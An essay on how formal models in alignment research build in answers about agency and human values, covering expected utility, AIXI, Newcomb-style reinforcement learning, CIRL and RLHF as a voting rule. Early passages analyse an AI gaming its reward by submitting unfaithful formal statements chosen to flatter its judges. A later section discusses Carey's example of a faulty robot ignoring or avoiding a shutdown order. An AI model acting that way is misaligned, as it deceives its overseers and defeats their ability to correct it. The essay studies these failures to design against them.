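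A bare formal statement leaves some room for persuasion, though less than an essay does. An AI can name a definition `ActsFreely` and add a comment explaining how well it fits ordinary usage. Neither the name nor the comment changes what the definition means in Lean, but a tired reader may rely on both. It would be safer to show readers the definition under a meaningless name and ask them what it describes.

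### Why philosophy is more exposed

Nobody could ask Erdős what he meant either, but Bloom could compare the 1997 wording with the 1996 paper and assume that Erdős wasn't asking something trivial. "Are we free?" has no author whose other papers might settle what it means, and different people mean different things by it. Choosing the hardest reading wouldn't help, because we have no reason to think that the hardest question is usually the one people mean when they ask about free will.

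Philosophers would also lack most of the warning signs. Buzzard had reason to be suspicious of a very short proof, but the proofs of the best-known philosophical theorems are often short. The faulty statement of problem 480 conflicted with a known theorem, but there are no established results about who is free that could expose a wrong definition of freedom. A society could rely on such a definition for decades, for example in its courts, without any obvious failure.

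The reward can also push an AI toward whatever its judges already believe. If people more readily accept flawed definitions that support their own view, an AI will earn the most reward by giving one-boxers a valid proof that they should take one box and two-boxers a valid proof that they should take both.

One advantage philosophers have is that they like to disagree. If an AI proved that people are free, skeptics about free will would examine its definition of freedom closely. But they would probably attack a faithful definition as hard as an unfaithful one, so their objections would be better evidence that a definition is unpopular than that it is wrong.

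### What the remedies require of the judge

One remedy is to judge the statement before anyone knows the result. In the opening example, an AI with a single proposal and no knowledge of what it can prove has a 5% chance of getting an unfaithful statement accepted, instead of 92%. This remedy fails if the AI has already searched in private, for example by trying 50 definitions, discarding those that don't give the rewarded answer and submitting the most convincing of the rest. To prevent this, developers could have a person, or a separate AI that gains nothing from the result, write the statement. They should also count the rejected proposals, since even five independent tries raise the chance to 23%. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, recommend reporting the intermediate work, human interventions and review history behind a result, which would make such a count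 possible.

This remedy assumes the judge can find flaws just by reading. Expert reviewers had approved the statements in DeepMind's library, yet an audit of 100 of them found at least 14 unfaithful. Only 3 of these weakened the intended claim. The remedy also assumes the judge can't guess the result, but in Newcomb's problem, a reader who sees the definition of "rational" can work out the answer in a minute.

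Developers could instead have several AIs formalize the question separately and use Lean to check whether their definitions are equivalent. Suppose each of two AIs writes a faithful version 30% of the time, all faithful versions are equivalent, and two unfaithful versions are equivalent 10% of the time. If Lean proves that the two versions are equivalent, they are 65% likely to be faithful. But AIs that have learned from the same judges may make the same mistakes. If two unfaithful versions are equivalent half the time, the likelihood drops to 27%, lower than the 30% for a single version.

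When the versions differ, the AIs can look for a case that the versions classify differently, and the judge only has to decide that case. This is much easier than judging a whole definition, as long as the case isn't the one in dispute. For the two definitions of "rational", that case would be Newcomb's problem itself, so the judge would still have to answer the original question.

A third approach is to reward rival AIs for finding mismatches, as Christiano hopes to do for software. If critics exposed 90% of the unfaithful statements that would otherwise pass, the false acceptance rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of 50 unfaithful statements passes would fall from 92% to 22%. This calculation again assumes that errors are independent. If the critics always miss the same kind of flaw, training will tend to produce statements with that flaw.

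The judge also has to tell good objections from bad ones. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge has the same incentive to mislead as the AI it criticizes, and it may persuade the judge to reject a faithful definition. Developers could limit this by accepting only objections that describe a particular case and include a Lean proof of what the definition implies about it. The judge then only has to decide whether that implication is wrong. Nearly everyone could do this for Gettier's story about the ten coins. But if a critic proved that a definition of consciousness applies to a large grid of XOR gates, Aaronson would reject the definition and Tononi would keep it.

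## Which questions about agents did alignment's formal models settle without argument?

A formalization can contain a built-in answer to a disputed question even when nobody had an incentive to put one there. Alignment researchers often reason about advanced AI with formal models of an agent, which is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and they took most of these models from economics and computer science. Three of the best known each contain such an answer, which critics eventually noticed.

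### Can an agent always rank two options?

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when we can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility. If a lottery gives outcome *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, *x*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on, its expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …, where *u* assigns a number to each outcome. Some *u* fits an agent's preferences in this way if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

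1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

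The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent forced to choose between options can do so without having ranked them, so completeness is not trivial. Suppose you can have a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still prefer neither even with the dollar, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this, because the egg and the egg with a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, although you prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

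The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness, which rules out such gaps, was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, a remark quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. They require only that someone could fill in the gaps without creating a contradiction.

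Writers on AI safety nevertheless often argued that advanced AIs would maximize expected utility. They claimed that certain "coherence theorems" show that any other agent can end up with something it considers worse than what it could have had. A sufficiently advanced AI, they argued, wouldn't let this happen. In 2023 Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows that every other agent is open to such losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro.

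The money pump is an argument that gaps in an agent's preferences are costly. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A− but ranks neither against B.

1. Someone offers B in exchange for A. The agent prefers neither, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers A− in exchange for B. Again it may accept.

The agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A. It can avoid this by never taking anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the album (B). Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A− to B. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump of this kind, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

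One commenter thought Thornley was unfair, because a summary in English can't list every assumption of a theorem and because others had already raised the substance of the criticism. To show that some coherence theorems exist, the commenter proved a small one about an agent that has a price for switching from any possible world to any other. The theorem assumes completeness without listing it as a premise, because the agent is defined as having a price for every pair of worlds.

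John Wentworth and David Lorell give a more serious reply in *Why Not Subagents*. They imagine choosing a pizza together when each can veto a change. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either topping. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it, even though accepting it might later have led to pepperoni.

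They can do better by signing a contract. John sometimes allows a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David sometimes allows a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they set the probabilities correctly, they end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them in. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that such gaps needn't make an agent worse off.

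Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that agents with preference gaps can avoid foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty, by choosing among whole plans with a rule similar to Thornley's. It also argues that following the rule doesn't gradually turn them into agents without gaps. A commenter on the paper objected that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

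Giving up completeness also raises new questions. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box seems better, because it offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. But however the coin landed, you have no preference between the two boxes' actual contents. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for taking the left box. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, with enough options, gaps in preferences also make the independence axiom conflict with another plausible principle, that you should prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

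The dispute matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AIs that don't resist being shut down. Anyone who thought a theorem ruled out gaps in capable agents would have had little reason to look for such a design. Continuity would also rule out the design proposed in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which gives an instruction to shut down absolute priority over an AI's other tasks. An AI that satisfied continuity would accept some small risk of disobeying the instruction to do its other tasks better.

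*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms in language models, though models that reasoned more before answering complied much better. This gives some support to the view that more capable AIs will look more like expected utility maximizers, but it doesn't show that they must.

### Is the agent part of the world?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which Marcus Hutter published in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, while acknowledging a large gap between the theory and today's AI. If the agent acts *m* times in total, then at step *k* it chooses:

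`a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · W`

Here *W* is the total weight of the programs that fit the history:

`W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q with U(q, a_1…a_m) = x_1…x_m`

In *W*, each *q* is a program that describes a possible world. A universal computer *U* runs *q* with the agent's actions *a* as input and, at each step, outputs *x*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. Only programs that reproduce the whole history count. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter has about a thousand times the weight. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights, assuming that it will also choose well later.

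Each program that AIXI considers as a possible world takes AIXI's actions as input from outside. None of these programs describes a world that contains AIXI, because the programs are all computable and AIXI isn't. AIXI can consider a world where the rewards stop once someone smashes a particular computer, but not one where smashing the computer changes how AIXI chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and mentions that it is often compared to someone playing a video game.

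People have long disputed whether minds stand outside the physical world, but few AI researchers would say that an AI does. A formal model that assumes it does is like an ecologist's equations that allow fractions of a rabbit. The assumption is false, and what matters is which conclusions depend on it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no fixed boundary with the world, and she is too small to hold a complete model of it. She can think about herself and try to improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but it leaves out these features of Emmy's situation.

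An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can get even an easy choice wrong. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

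With enough time to search, it takes the $5:

1. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".
2. If there is a proof of *P*, the program finds it and takes the $5.
3. Then *P* is true. The program does get $5, and the part about the $10 is trivially true because the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the program's logic can prove this.
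5. A result called Löb's theorem states that whenever a system like this can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, it can also prove *P*.
6. So there is a proof of *P*, and the program takes the $5.

A proof assistant would accept every step, but the statement is wrong in how it formalizes "if". In ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, but someone deciding what to do wants to know what would happen if they took the $10. Researchers still disagree about how to formalize this second kind of "if".

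People have tried to put AIXI back into the world since at least 2012, when Orseau and Ring proposed several ways to do it. In the most extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They are more impressed by a 2015 version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose agent can reason about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. But this version still requires unlimited computation.

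A more direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter write that people usually assumed this would fail but hadn't proved it. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, the agent can't reliably learn even a world that only repeats each action back to it. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose those actions. A slightly different version of the agent does learn every deterministic world.

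*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a much larger theory in which agents predict themselves as part of the universe. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself because the copy will presumably do the same. This is evidential decision theory, one of the two sides in the dispute over Newcomb's problem. The paper defends this view openly, so it doesn't quite settle the question without argument. But someone who adopted the theory only because it puts the agent inside the world would also be taking a side on what counts as a rational choice.

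### Can the world respond to an agent's policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and two functions. *T*(*s*, *a*) gives the probabilities of the next state after action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the reward when the next state is *s*′. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Neither *T* nor *R* takes π as an input, so the policy can affect the next state and the reward only through the actions the agent takes.

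Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give self-driving cars as a case where this goes wrong. If one car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which to expect, careful driving may well work best. But if thousands of these cars drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of the cars. Bell and colleagues therefore define a more general model in which both functions can also depend on π.

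Newcomb's problem fits this model if the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how a random choice will turn out. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. In their version, taking one box pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Taking both pays 15 with probability *p* and otherwise 5. One box is therefore worth 10*p* on average and both are worth 10*p* + 5, so taking both always looks better by 5. But the average reward from following the policy is

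*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

The agent earns the most, 10, by always taking one box. A common kind of learning agent estimates the value of each action and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. If such an agent's behavior converges in this problem while it still occasionally tries both actions, it ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that such agents can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose every action is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. Some agents never settle. In one example, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city, Damascus or Aleppo, where he expects to find the agent. The best policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. An agent that nearly always takes the action that currently looks best can't settle on this policy, because it never chooses evenly between two actions.

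They also mention in a footnote that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle another version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, even if the agent chooses at random. With the 99% accurate predictor from the earlier example, an agent that learned from its rewards would take one box. So the same learning method can lead to either answer, depending on which version a researcher writes down, and the researcher may never have thought about what makes a choice rational.

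The decision theory an agent follows can also depend on who sets its rewards. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximize a score from an overseer who estimates how good each action was. The overseer needs a decision theory to make that estimate, and in some situations the agent's behavior follows the overseer's theory instead of the agent's own.

Bell and colleagues don't recommend abandoning the usual methods. They think most real situations involve predictors only to some extent, and they point out that the usual methods sometimes find the best policy anyway. For example, in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some agents learn to choose evenly among the three moves.

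Other researchers have changed the model. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the environment simulate the agent. One of its environments rewards the agent for doing what it would have done if all its earlier rewards had been zero. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a simple agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it judges each policy by the worst result that any of those hypotheses allows. This rule for acting under uncertainty is disputed, and the paper's test assumes that taking one box is right.

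### What it took to notice the assumptions

People noticed these assumptions without settling the questions behind them. Thornley and Wentworth disagree about whether capable AIs will have preferential gaps, but they can agree that an expected utility maximizer has none. A two-boxer and a one-boxer can both see that *T*(*s*, *a*) doesn't depend on the policy. This helps the four-step plan, because a reader can sometimes find a built-in answer without knowing the right one.

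But it often took a long time. Thornley's post came sixteen years after Omohundro's paper, though some critics had made similar points in between. Researchers were using Markov decision processes by the 1950s, and philosophers have discussed Newcomb's problem since 1969. Yet in 2021 Bell and colleagues wrote that such problems were largely absent from work on reinforcement learning. In both cases, people in a neighboring field already knew about the question. An AI that had read both literatures might have made the connection much sooner.

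Some assumptions are also harder to see than others. Completeness is on the list of axioms, so a careful reader will come across it. But reinforcement learning has no axiom that the world doesn't respond to the agent's policy. The assumption is there only because the functions don't take π as an input. The commenter's theorem about prices assumed completeness in the same way. A reader who checked every stated assumption would miss both. It might help to have an AI list what each function in a formal statement can't depend on, and then ask the reader whether each omission is acceptable.

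These three cases probably make built-in answers look easier to find than they are, because they include only answers that somebody found. Suppose a model has ten built-in answers, five easy to notice and five hard. Each year, critics have a 20% chance of noticing each easy one and a 1% chance of noticing each hard one. After twenty years, they will have noticed about six, including about five easy ones. Someone who studied only those six would conclude that critics usually notice built-in answers within a few years, even though about four hard ones were still unnoticed.

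Two teams can estimate how many of a model's built-in assumptions they have both missed, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. The teams examine the model separately and compare lists. Suppose one finds six assumptions, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The first team found three of the second team's five, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the assumptions, there are about ten. The two lists contain eight between them, so both teams missed about two. This works only if what one team misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Two teams of reinforcement learning researchers who had never heard of Newcomb's problem might produce identical lists and estimate that they had missed nothing, even though both had overlooked the missing π.

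## Which questions about human values did alignment's formal models settle without argument?

To train an AI to do what people want, researchers first need an exact way to represent what people want, usually a number for the AI to make as large as possible. Three common ways of defining that number each assume an answer to a question about human values.

### Can a sum of rewards express every goal?

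In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives at each step. Rewards in a Markov decision process depend only on the latest step, so researchers call them Markov rewards. The value of a whole history is then the sum of the values of its steps, perhaps with later steps counting for less. Some philosophers deny this about human lives, because they think the value of a life depends on whether it gets better or worse as well as on how good its moments are.

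Even some very simple tasks can't be expressed by giving each action a fixed reward. Suppose a robot visits Ann and then Ben, and gives each a red or a blue cup. Their mother wants the cups to be different but doesn't mind who gets which color. The robot knows only whom it is visiting, so each of the four possible gifts has a fixed reward. Together, the two plans she likes (red for Ann and blue for Ben, or the reverse) contain the same four gifts as the two she dislikes (both red or both blue). The two pairs of plans therefore have the same total reward, so the good plans can't both score higher than both bad ones.

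This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events, and prove that for each kind there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. They also sampled random tasks in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function.

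Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. So a computer can check whether a reward function is faithful to a task, but only after someone has specified exactly which behavior is acceptable, which may be the hard part.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then found the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences over histories, including gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms behind expected utility and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. The value of a history then has the form

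`u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)`

where *t* is the first step, *h* is everything after it, *r* is the reward and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on *t*. The fifth axiom means that putting the same experience in front of two futures can weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. The mother's preference breaks this axiom. After a red cup for Ann she wants a blue one for Ben, and after a blue cup she wants a red one. Promises are similar, because whether you should give someone $20 tomorrow may depend on whether you borrowed it today.

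I think this theorem is a success for formalization. People used to argue about a slogan, and now anyone who doubts it can say which axiom they reject and give an example, much as Turing's readers could check his claims about the clerk one at a time. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the expected risk of an accident at or below 1%. Plan X earns $10 with a 2% risk, and plan Y earns $5 with a 1% risk. Only Y meets the limit, so the company prefers Y. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays in the garage, earning nothing at no risk. X then earns $5 on average with a 1% risk, and Y earns $2.50 with a 0.5% risk. Both meet the limit, so the company prefers X. Independence doesn't allow this reversal, so anyone who accepts all five axioms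 has ruled out limits of this kind.

Besides the axioms, the theorem assumes that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. A guard who would take a bribe but is never offered one therefore counts as no worse than an honest guard, though someone who cares about character might disagree.

Defenders can reply that the agent should remember more. If the robot's state includes the color of Ann's cup, the mother's task becomes easy to express, and if rewards can depend on the entire history, the four expected utility axioms are enough. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn such general rewards. Extra memory also doesn't help with goals that someone can't rank. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude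 such goals, and recommends openness to other ways of describing an agent's purpose.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for dropping the reward function and planning directly from goals and constraints. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals' drives act more like minimum requirements than like amounts to maximize. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, keep rewards but treat them as one language among several for stating preferences, which lets us ask what each language can express.

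### Does a person have a fixed reward function?

A designer can also choose the wrong rewards. If a vacuum robot gets a reward for each piece of dirt it cleans up, it does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a machine should instead learn what a person wants while helping them. They describe a game between a person and a robot, who both receive the same reward at each step:

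`R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)`

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a_H* and *a_R* are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, and θ never changes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the person.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. If the person does this and the robot expects them to act as if alone, the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it initially considered every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. But if the person makes one of each and the robot understands the hint, it makes 50 of each, worth 50.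 The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, which earlier models left out.

The model takes for granted that there is a fixed θ to teach and that the robot knows how θ leads to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, looked at what happens without the assumption about behavior. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. Suppose Sam buys a lottery ticket every week. We could explain this in several ways:

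- Sam enjoys gambling and is good at getting what he wants.
- Sam wants to save money but overestimates his chances of winning.
- Sam hates gambling and always does the opposite of what would satisfy him.
- Sam wants nothing, and his planner just makes him buy tickets.

Watching Sam for longer won't settle it, because each kind of explanation can be extended to fit everything he will ever do. Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Sam's behavior, so it can't be much simpler than a plain description of that behavior. "Sam wants nothing and just does these things" adds almost nothing to the description, so it is among the simplest explanations. And if we reverse both the planner and the reward function in the most sensible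 explanation, the result is about as simple and fits the same behavior, but gives Sam the opposite values.

The argument relies on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly. Still, I think behavior alone can't tell us what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They conclude that a machine needs some normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They also notice that people often agree on when someone is irrational, so people must already share such assumptions.

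One candidate assumption is that people make mistakes mainly because they have limited time, memory and attention. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, starting from this assumption may avoid the problem, since it favors explanations in which people are trying to get what they want. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) showed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the game doesn't need a perfectly rational person. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the robot still needs some account of how people choose, and it can't get one from observation alone.

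Even perfectly rational behavior can leave a robot unsure of a person's goal. Suppose someone takes the only good road to the bakery, which is also one of two equally good roads to the bank. A robot that thought the two destinations equally likely should then be only two-thirds sure that the person is going to the bakery. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit and studies how a person can get past it by choosing actions that teach the robot their goal.

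### Is an order to stop only evidence?

Supporters of the cooperative game hoped it would also make machines willing to be switched off. A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to obey an order to stop, because the order suggests that carrying on would be bad. This works if the robot's beliefs about θ are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single wrong sign can remove the robot's reason to obey.

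In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and carrying on is really worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then values carrying on at 2 or 54, and stopping at 0. It may treat an order to stop as evidence about θ, but it carries on because stopping looks worse to it whatever θ is. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and the person loses 50 in each, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The person can never gain more than 2, so the game isn't worth playing.

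If the programmers make the robot obey every order to stop, the person can get an average reward of 0.9. But in another version, the faulty robot avoids the place where it could receive the order. Carey accepts that the earlier theorems hold when the model is free of errors, but he objects that people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where the model has errors.

The game treats an order as evidence about what would be good for the person and gives it no authority of its own. People disagree about this in ordinary life. Some think a doctor should respect a patient's refusal of treatment because it usually shows what is best for the patient, and others think the patient has a right to refuse whether or not refusing is best.

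### Are preferences all that matters?

A person might also have no θ. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may have a preferential gap between these options, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that if values can't be compared, the utility function the robot is trying to learn doesn't exist.

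But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a more basic problem than gaps, because a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons for the ordering. An assistant that learns you prefer one draft of a letter to another can't tell what you would think of a third unless it knows whether you liked the first for being honest, kind or short. People also work out many of their preferences from such reasons only when they have to choose, and later change those preferences. A machine that maximizes satisfied preferences might do well by changing what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring success by expressed preferences can't distinguish this from respecting people's choices.

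They accept rewards for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality and a single score works well enough. For a general assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with standards for what makes a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes "thick models of value", which keep more of the structure and meaning of people's values than a ranking does. These proposals are probably more faithful to what people mean by "values", but harder to make exact. Someone has to say what a good assistant is, and people will disagree about that as well.

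Two recent papers on the original game keep the assumption that the person and the machine share one objective. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the game up to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ, whereas earlier studies had often used around ten reward parameters or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient ways for both players to learn.

### Who wins when people disagree?

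When companies train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually show people two answers at a time and ask which is better. A program then gives each answer a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of someone preferring *a* to *b* comes as close as possible to

`e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))`

and the company uses the scores as rewards. This treats disagreement as noise around a single true score. But people may disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores then rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favorite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.

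Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 each | 0 each | 120 | 60% |
| B | 1 each | 2 each | 140 | 70% |
| C | 0 each | 1 each | 40 | 20% |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, yet B gets the most points and the highest score. The best-fitting scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

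This happens because the best-fitting scores correctly predict each answer's total number of wins, even when they get particular pairs wrong. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every rival, so it must have won more comparisons in total. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random and a program that can give any answer any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

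The result also depends on which answers the company includes. All 100 people prefer B to C, but without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. People can also exploit the rule. If 21 of A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B drops to 119 points and A wins.

Majority rule isn't obviously better. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college advice to students, most of them from well-off families. The well-off students would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a few others badly need to know about it. Suppose including the information lowers the welfare of 80 students by 1 unit each and raises the welfare of the other 20 by 20 units each. Including it does far more good than harm but loses the vote by 80 to 20. The planner in Harsanyi's theorem could add up these amounts, but comparisons don't record them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove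 that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

The same thing can happen when one company asks for two things. In a dataset from Anthropic, some people had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A program that learned from both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% when it learned only from the judgments about harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues then had the program estimate a range of scores for each answer and rate the answer by the low end of that range. This cut the figure to 13% and made the program only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers.

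Borda count has defenders. In the example, nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last, so B is arguably the better compromise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on how far the Borda winner can fall short of the best average utility, if people choose more consistently when they care more. Borda count may well be a sensible choice, but people who thought they were estimating a score didn't know they were choosing it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same complaint.

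Researchers can now choose a voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) describes training methods that follow other voting rules. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a rule that would pick A here, and that picks at random when majority preferences form a cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size, so the chatbot might give answer A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. Even how a company collects its data can matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that standard training does follow the majority if only one person judges each pair.

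### Why these assumptions became standard

Researchers mostly adopted these models for reasons that had little to do with faithfulness. Abel and Ho write that much of the history of rewards has been about convenience. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s that solves a long problem by breaking it into steps. In the cooperative game, the fixed θ is the only thing the person knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the best strategies exponentially easier to compute than in games of this kind generally. The game would lose this advantage if θ changed or if the person were still working it out.

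Comparisons became the usual data partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. The idea that a utility function can represent what someone wants came from economics. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this approach as still dominant.

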